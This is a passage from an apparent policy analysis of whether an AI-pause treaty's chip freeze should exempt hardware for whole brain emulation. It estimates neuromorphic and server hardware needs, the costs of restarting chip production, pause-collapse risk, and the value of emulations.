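SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden, is more flexible. Each chip has about 150 small, general-purpose ARM processor cores, the type found in phones. The largest machine began operating in April 2025 with 35,000 chips and over five million cores, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). It can simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time, according to NEST Conference's *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025).

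Memory is again the main shortage. Tom's Hardware's *'Brain-inspired' supercomputer with no GPUs or storage switched on* describes a smaller SpiNNaker2 system at Sandia that mimics 150–180 million neurons. Each of its 24 boards has 96 gigabytes of LPDDR4, a low-power memory common in phones. That is slightly more memory than an H100 has, but it is slower. Dividing the core count by the cores per chip gives 48 chips per board, so each chip has 2 gigabytes.

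The last column below shows how many of each would be needed to hold a human brain. For TrueNorth and Hala Point, this is 170 trillion synapses divided by the number of synapses each can hold. For SpiNNaker2, it is the 2.7 petabytes of a five-compartment model without long-term learning, divided by the available memory. This assumes that Dresden's chips have as much memory as Sandia's.

| Hardware | Neurons | Synapses or memory | Needed for one human brain |
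|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, one chip | 1 million | 256 million synapses | about 660,000 |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion synapses | about 1,330 |
| Sandia's SpiNNaker2 system | 150–180 million | 2.3 terabytes | about 1,170 |
| Dresden's SpiNNaker2 system | up to 5 billion | about 70 terabytes | about 39 |

Thirty-nine copies of the Dresden machine, with about 1.35 million chips in total, could hold the model but might not run it at normal speed. Updating the neurons' voltages alone would take about 1.5 billion operations per second on every core, which is probably too much for cores designed to save power. An emulation with long-term learning would need twice the memory.

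Producing that many chips would be a huge increase in output for a small company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M*, reports that Sparxity, the firm behind SpiNNaker2, has made just over 70,000 chips across three designs. It has installed 12 racks and has more than 30 customers. In October it installed a system with 656,640 cores at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, according to Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*. That is about 4,300 chips. If they perform like the ones in Dresden, they could simulate around 600 million simple neurons.

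### Brain chips that turn into AI chips

The same company shows how easily brain-inspired designs can carry over to AI. It began in 2021 as SpiNNcloud, with a chip inspired by the brain. In October 2026 it renamed itself Sparxity, and it will spend its new funding on AI chips.

Sparxity's plan relies on what it calls dynamic sparsity. Many AI models use only a small part of their network for any one task, and Sparxity's chips skip the rest, much as a neuromorphic chip skips idle synapses. The company aims to run very sparse models up to 44 times faster. Its next chip, SpiNNext, is designed for generative AI, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database. Its investors include Richard Socher, who founded the company Recursive Superintelligence.

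Even SpiNNaker2, which was designed only partly for brain simulation, has separate circuits for machine learning. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (2025), these circuits run AI more efficiently than graphics chips do. Stanciuc reports a company's claim that its systems use 18 times less energy for certain machine learning work.

These are mostly a company's claims and targets. The 44-fold figure is for running finished models, and nobody has shown that Sparxity's chips would be good at training a large language model. Still, far more customers want AI than brain simulations, so a company that makes irregular, event-driven hardware has a strong commercial reason to look for AI models that suit it.

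A freeze could increase that pressure. If emulation hardware were the only kind still improving, anyone who wanted better AI would try to make it run on that hardware. Scher and colleagues raise a similar concern when they define AI, warning that a ban on only machine learning could encourage researchers to invent kinds of AI that fall outside it. An exemption defined by today's AI methods could go out of date in the same way.

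Governments could reduce the risk by leaving out the machine learning circuits, restricting sales to emulation sites and buying the chips themselves, so that the manufacturer didn't need AI customers. They would also have to test new AI methods on the hardware periodically. Special chips could be safer than more H100s under those conditions, but otherwise the exemption would fund research into a new kind of AI chip.

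Special chips could at least avoid competing with AI for scarce high-bandwidth memory. The brain simulator SpiNNaker2 uses the type of memory found in phones instead, though chips that did the same would have to compete with phones for it.

### Could ordinary servers run an emulation?

MIRI's treaty would let members sell each other advanced chips that aren't AI chips, and its production cap would cover only AI chips. A research group might therefore be able to buy as many ordinary servers as it could afford.

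Suppose each server has 1 terabyte of memory, does 10 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits and can move 800 gigabytes per second between its memory and processors. These are assumed round numbers for a large modern server. A five-compartment emulation with learning, event-driven updates and 32-bit numbers would then need:

- 5.4 petabytes ÷ 1 terabyte = 5,400 servers to hold it
- 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 10 trillion FLOP/s = 120,000 servers for arithmetic at normal speed
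- 45,000 to 136,000 servers for moving data at normal speed

The last range uses the same assumptions about memory traffic as the earlier H100 estimate, with each neuron firing once a second.

Servers have plenty of memory but are too slow, which is the opposite of the H100's problem. Running an emulation at normal speed would take at least 120,000 servers. If each cost $20,000, that many would cost $2.4 billion, almost five times as much as 20,000 H100s.

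A slower emulation would be much more practical. The 5,400 servers that could hold the model would cost about $108 million at the same assumed price, and would run it about 20 to 25 times slower than a living brain. Over a 30-year pause, the emulated person would experience around 16 months, or about seven weeks if the software used only a tenth of the servers' speed. Existing brain simulations use an even smaller share, so a slower emulation would still need much better software.

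The table compares how useful each machine would be for AI. It assumes that training could use 40% of each machine's arithmetic capacity, which is generous to the servers because their connections are slower.

| Hardware | Speed of the emulation | Time to train with 10^24 FLOP | Time to train with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | About normal | 35 hours | 4.8 months |
| Special machine with just enough arithmetic | About normal | 24 days | 6.6 years |
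| 120,000 servers | Normal at best | 24 days | 6.6 years |
| 5,400 servers | 20–25 times slower | 18 months | about 150 years |

A slow emulation on 5,400 servers would be almost worthless to someone trying to break the pause. Building it would also do little to make AI computing cheaper, since factories already make server processors and memory in large numbers for other customers.

The servers might still need inspection. If inspectors treated their processors as AI chips, each server would count as about 0.02 H100-equivalents under the treaty's formula, and around 800 would reach the limit of 16. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among their examples of clusters that would need monitoring. Some newer server processors contain circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, and regulators might put those processors under the production cap.

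### Better process nodes

Renewed progress in manufacturing would be much harder to confine to emulation. A factory that can fit more transistors onto an emulation chip can do the same for an AI chip. The factory would gain experience with the new process, and memory companies would develop faster products to match. Even if governments allowed only emulation designs to use the new process, a country that left the treaty could adapt an AI design to it.

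How much damage this would do depends on what emulation needs. The table assumes that a project has $520 million to spend on chips (the price of 20,000 H100s) and that progress continues at the recent rate of 49% a year. The last column gives the chip cost of a 100-day, 10^26 FLOP training run. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit speed, that run needs about 29,000 H100s, or about $760 million at $26,000 each. The earlier figure of $365 million assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic and a higher price per chip.

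| What the project wants to run | Improvement needed | Years of progress | Cost of the AI training chips by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One five-compartment emulation | None | 0 | $760 million |
| Ten five-compartment emulations | 10-fold | 6 | $76 million |
| A human cortex as detailed as the simulated mouse cortex | 300-fold | 14 | $2.5 million |
| A brain with the chemistry inside its cells | 7.5 million-fold | 40 | about $100 |

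These figures are rough, because they cover only arithmetic and assume efficient software. But they show that the exemption would do the most harm in the cases where emulation needs it most. Emulation doesn't need better nodes if five compartments are enough, but if it has to include the chemistry inside cells, progress would have to continue until anyone could afford a dangerous training run.

Emulation would also benefit less from the progress than AI would. AI training benefits mainly from processing power, while a five-compartment emulation is limited by memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, El Capitan has 540 times the memory of the Earth Simulator but about 42,400 times the processing power.

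A narrower exemption could let memory improve while processors stayed frozen. Scher and colleagues say memory matters less for AI training than the number of operations per second. The possible saving for AI is also limited, because memory makes up about 45% of the cost of making Nvidia's B200. Even free memory would lower costs only about as much as the current trend does in a year and a half.

Faster memory would do more harm than that, because it would help AI services that spend much of their time waiting for data. Governments might allow progress in ordinary memory but not in the high-bandwidth kind. This would suit special emulation chips, which could use a lot of slower memory. It would help emulations on servers less, because they run short of speed before memory.

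### Could emulation research speed up AI?

Emulation research could also weaken a pause without any new chips, by helping people find better AI algorithms. For this reason, some people who would welcome a finished emulation oppose working towards one. They expect researchers to understand parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole person. An accurate model of how one kind of neuron learns might be very useful to an AI company, even if it is far too little for an emulation. They think emulation research does harm until it succeeds completely, and that most projects won't succeed.

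Two shortcuts might make emulation easier, but neither removes this worry. Researchers could leave out the rules for long-term learning, which are probably the most valuable part for AI, but the emulation might then behave like a person for only a minute or so. They could also use machine learning to fill in whatever they didn't understand about the brain. That might make the model more capable without making it more human, which would defeat much of the purpose of emulating someone people trust.

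The memo that estimated 20,000 H100s per emulation gives reasons to expect only a small effect on AI progress. Of 20 major advances in deep learning, it counts two that owed a lot to neuroscience, both from before 1990: the idea of a neural network and a design for recognising images. Five more had a weak connection, and 13, including the transformer, had none. Its central guess is that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day for each year it is away.

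People who worry about emulation research can accept that AI has taken little from neuroscience. They think this is because neuroscience hasn't yet discovered how the brain learns, which an emulation project would be trying to discover. Flourish, a company with a reported $500 million in funding, is already looking for the brain's core algorithm.

Even a small yearly contribution adds up over a long pause. If neuroscience kept producing 3% of a normal year's AI progress every year, the total after 30 years would be almost 11 months of normal progress. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, that would cut the computing needed for a dangerous AI by a factor of 2.7. At 10%, the total would be three years of progress and a factor of 27, which would undermine the pause as much as eight years of chips getting cheaper.

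These figures assume that AI developers could use everything neuroscientists found. A pause that restricted AI research would make that harder, and Article IX of MIRI's treaty would require each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. Scher and colleagues compare their research limits to a 1946 American law that made nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone produced it. Mapping the brain's wiring could probably stay public, since a map doesn't show how the brain learns. Learning rules might need stricter treatment, but keeping them secret would slow emulation, because other laboratories would need them to test their models.

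## Could the freeze be lifted later, once emulation is ready for more hardware?

Governments could hold the freeze until researchers had emulated a mouse, and only then decide whether human emulation needs more hardware. This wouldn't slow emulation much, because the early work needs few chips. But restarting chip production would be slow. A chip factory takes two to four years to build, and an industry that had shut down might need a decade to recover. The pause could collapse in the meantime. People also disagree about whether emulations would make anyone safer, and those who doubt it have little reason to ease the freeze.

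### Why hardware can wait

Schons thinks researchers must first master a brain with fewer than a million neurons, then a mouse brain, then a human brain. The dates and costs below are Schons's optimistic estimates. The chip counts are for models with five compartments per neuron.

| Emulation | When | Cost | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | In 3–8 years | About $100 million | 1 |
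| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | About 45 |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | About 20,000 |

Human brain emulation could be delayed by 20 to 50 years. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole process as much as it shortens some parts, because people still have to prepare and image brain tissue, and chemistry limits how fast they can do it.

Researchers also have a strong reason to emulate a mouse before a human. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that failed to record an important molecule couldn't scan the same brain again. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the LessWrong memo, researchers would almost certainly want to emulate at least one mouse before scanning a human, and cautious ones might add monkeys. Scaling down the human estimate by neuron count gives roughly 1,400 H100s for a macaque.

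Researchers could use frozen hardware to test whether five compartments are enough. The mouse cortex simulation run on Fugaku has hundreds of compartments per neuron. Running it in real time would need about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 3,500 H100s with perfectly efficient software. Researchers could then simulate the same mouse at both levels of detail and compare the results. Success in a mouse wouldn't prove that the same level of detail is enough for a human, since nobody can test a mouse for human language or judgement, but it would be far better evidence than anyone has now.

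### Results that would trigger a decision

A government could reasonably wait for all of these before considering more hardware:

- An emulated fly or zebrafish behaves, learns and remembers like the real animal in tests that the modellers didn't use to fit it.
- An emulated mouse does the same, and stays stable over weeks of simulated time.
- Researchers have run the mouse at several levels of detail and found the simplest one that passes.
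- Programmers have made the software efficient enough that better code can't make up the shortage.
- The scanning method works on large pieces of human brain, and somebody has agreed to pay for a whole one.

The third result matters most. The table shows what it would imply for a human, using the earlier hardware estimates.

| What the mouse needed | Hardware for a human | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
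| Five compartments, with memory savings | 20,000 H100s | Keep the freeze |
| Five compartments, with fewer savings | 56,000 H100s or more | Keep the freeze and assign more existing chips |
| Hundreds of compartments | About 6 million H100s for the cortex alone | Consider easing |
| The chemistry inside cells | Thousands of times the world's stock | Keep the freeze and look for simpler rules |

There is a real case for easing the freeze only in the third row. Six million H100s would cost about $156 billion, and a government could use them to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 12 hours. Waiting 14 years for chips to improve 300-fold would also make AI computing 300 times cheaper. A compromise would allow about six years of progress, enough for a tenfold improvement, and then freeze chips again. An emulation project could buy 200,000 of the new chips and run the cortex at about a third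 of normal speed. But AI computing would also be ten times cheaper, and a second freeze wouldn't restore the old price.

Someone would have to judge whether the tests had been passed. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers the similar problem of when to end limits on AI. It recommends a fixed period, with a new organisation set up at the start to specify the conditions for safe development afterwards. A body like that could design the tests in the years before a mouse emulation. It should be independent of the emulation projects, because they would get better computers if they reported that today's chips weren't enough.

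Scher and colleagues say that countries could change the training thresholds after MIRI's treaty takes effect. But either the United States or China could block any easing. A project might spend billions of dollars scanning a brain and then be unable to get the computer to run it.

### How long a restart takes

VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, examined about 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. Production began an average of 682 days after construction started, not counting the time spent getting permits beforehand. The average in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's average was 642. More recently, Semiconductor Digest reported about 20 months for one very large factory in Taiwan and 38 months for American factories, although the American figure includes permits and design.

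Starting with an existing building may not save much time. Intel halted work on its Fab 42 in Arizona in January 2014, when the building had heating and ventilation but no chipmaking equipment, according to bit-tech's *Intel announces plan to bring Arizona's Fab 42 online* (2017). In 2017 Intel decided to spend another $7 billion to finish it and expected that to take three to four years. Evertiq's *Intel’s massive expansion in Arizona is finally operational* reports that the factory eventually opened.

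The Japanese chipmaker Renesas closed its Kofu factory in October 2014, decided in May 2022 to reopen it, and began operating it again in April 2024, with mass production planned for 2025. Renesas invested 90 billion yen in the reopening. A new factory would have cost hundreds of billions, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Renesas reopens previously shuttered Japanese chip fab*. But Kofu makes power chips, which control the flow of electricity and are much simpler than AI processors.

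Intel and Renesas could also draw on experienced staff and buy equipment from a working industry. After a long worldwide halt, nobody could. The delay would therefore depend on the kind of freeze:

- Under a production cap, governments could raise the limit, and factories with spare capacity could respond within months.
- Under a production halt, the first new chips might take two to four years if the equipment makers had survived, and perhaps a decade if they hadn't.
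- Under a technology freeze, engineers would have to resume research that had stopped years earlier. The six years for a tenfold improvement would begin only once they were back at their old pace.

Governments could save time by starting to build the factory when the mouse emulation passes its tests, so that construction and the human scan finish at about the same time.

### What hard drives did after the Thai floods

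In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit factories that made at least a quarter of the world's hard drives. Gwern uses the aftermath to ask whether an industry makes up for lost progress.

Gwern assumed the price of storage had been halving every year. In March 2011 a 1.5-terabyte drive cost $51, so by March 2012 a 3-terabyte drive should have cost about $50. But the cheapest one cost $200. Gwern estimated the floods had set progress back by two years.

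Prices did not fall unusually fast after the flood, even though research had continued while the factories were under water and manufacturers had the delayed improvements to put into production. Gwern predicted that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014 even without any catching up, but it bought only 33.

The floods weren't the only cause. Byrne (2015), in *Prices for Data Storage Equipment and the State of IT Innovation*, notes that the amount of data that could fit on a given area of disk grew 30% a year from 2003 to 2010, but only about 10% a year after that. *Patting Myself On The Back* (2017) includes an estimate that storage in 2014 cost over seven times as much as the old trend implied, but dates the start of the slowdown to 2010, before the floods. Gwern also points to mergers that left only three manufacturers.

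The prices that the backup company Backblaze paid for hard drives came back down after the flood, but did not return to the old trend. They took two years to reach their pre-flood level, according to Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives*. In 2017 the company announced that prices couldn't fall much further. Its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* later admitted that this was wrong, after its average price had fallen from 3.3 cents per gigabyte to 1.4 cents by November 2022. If prices had kept falling as they did in the two years before 2011, they would have reached about 0.14 cents, a tenth of what Backblaze paid.

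The case is weak evidence of how much damage an interruption does, because the trend was already breaking down. It is better evidence that an industry may not catch up afterwards. A chip freeze would last much longer than the floods and would also stop research, so emulation projects should expect improvement to resume from the frozen level, at the old pace or slower.

Slow recovery would be good for the pause, because AI hardware wouldn't improve quickly either. But chip designers might keep working out ideas on paper during a 20-year freeze, so the first new chips could be a large improvement. We can learn little about that from the floods.

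### A pause that might collapse

Waiting for hardware is risky if the pause may not last. The memo uses a simple model of this risk to estimate the value of funding emulation research early. In the model, a pause has the same chance, *h*, of collapsing each month. Emulation takes *T* months to build, and extra funding would save Δ months. The saving matters only if the pause lasts *T* months and then collapses within the next Δ.

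- The chance that the pause lasts *T* months is about e^(−hT).
- The chance that it then collapses within Δ months is 1 − e^(−hΔ), which is close to hΔ when Δ is short.
- Multiplying these gives the value of the saving, V ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT).
- To find the *h* at which V is largest, set its slope, Δ × e^(−hT) × (1 − hT), to zero. This gives h = 1/T.
- Putting that back into the formula gives a maximum of V = Δ/(eT), where e is about 2.718.

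Saving time matters most when the pause is expected to last about as long as the work takes. If the pause is very stable, emulation will arrive before it ends even without the extra funding, and if it is very unstable, it will collapse long before emulation is ready even with the funding. The memo assumes that the work takes only 12 months (*T*) because highly capable AI helps, and that $100 million shortens it by 0.3 months. Under these assumptions, the funding raises the chance of finishing emulation before the pause ends by at most 0.9 percentage points.

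The same reasoning applies to a delay. Suppose the research takes 20 years, roughly Schons's optimistic estimate, and the hardware takes another five. If the yearly risk of collapse is *r*, the chance of collapse during those five years is 1 − (1 − r)^5.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Pause lasts 20 years | Pause lasts 25 years | Collapse during the wait, if it lasted 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 78% | 5% |
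| 2% | 67% | 60% | 10% |
| 5% | 36% | 28% | 23% |
| 10% | 12% | 7% | 41% |

Seen from the start of the pause, the five-year wait lowers the chance of getting an emulation in time by 4 to 8 percentage points. The loss is greatest at a yearly risk of about 5%, which matches the formula's value of 1/20.

Governments could avoid the wait by easing the freeze in year 15, before the research was finished. But easing might make the pause less stable. If the pause normally has a 2% risk of collapsing each year, easing early helps only if it keeps that risk below about 4% a year for the next five years. That assumes emulation is certain to need the hardware. If there is only a one in four chance that it will, the limit falls to about 2.5%, which is a good reason to wait for the mouse results.

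Assuming a constant risk is a simplification, because a treaty might become more stable as countries got used to inspections, or less stable as chipmaking skills spread.

### Would emulations be worth the risk?

The memo estimates a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and that the world would also agree to a pause. It assumes that, in that case, getting emulations before the pause collapsed would cut existential risk by ten percentage points. Multiplying these figures by a typical 0.3% from the timing model gives a risk reduction of 0.0003 percentage points for $100 million of early funding.

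A government deciding whether to ease a freeze would already have its pause, so the 1% figure would be too low. It would still have to consider the memo's doubts about emulations themselves. An hour of an emulated person's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a living expert. Small errors in the model could leave the emulated person "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in the strange situation of being emulated. Researchers can also study human values by interviewing living people, which doesn't require destroying a brain.

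People who value emulation for safety do so because it is difficult to give an AI good values. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presents emulation as a possible source of software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". The strategy works only if advanced AI does not arrive very soon, researchers can speed up emulation considerably, and the faster work does not create other risks. A pause would give researchers time to develop emulation before advanced AI arrives.

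It would also weaken the argument about cost, because the cheap advanced AI that would otherwise outcompete emulations would be illegal. Living experts would still be far cheaper than emulations, so supporters have to base their case on things only a copy can do. Governments could test one copy of a trusted person in thousands of situations before giving another copy responsibility. Researchers could also try to make an emulation more intelligent in small steps, returning to a saved version if its character changed. The memo's objection is that even minor chemical changes can alter someone's personality, and making a person much smarter is a far bigger change.

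A rough calculation shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose that successful emulations would reduce existential risk by ten percentage points, and that a collapse of the pause would increase it by ten. If the risk of collapse is 2% a year, the pause has a 90% chance of surviving the five-year wait. If easing doubled the yearly risk over those five years, it would add about nine percentage points to the chance of collapse. Easing would then be worthwhile only if emulations had at least a 10% chance of delivering that benefit. If the doubled risk lasted 20 years, because the cheaper chips would still be around, the required chance would be about 25%. If a collapse would be much worse than assumed here, the required chance would be higher.

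The first human emulation might not be a copy of a trusted person. Schons expects early emulations to be generic, because researchers will probably have to combine data from many brains. A government considering easing the freeze to allow emulations of trusted people could therefore also require a test in which researchers teach one mouse a task, scan both it and an untrained mouse, and check whether only the trained mouse's emulation remembers the task.
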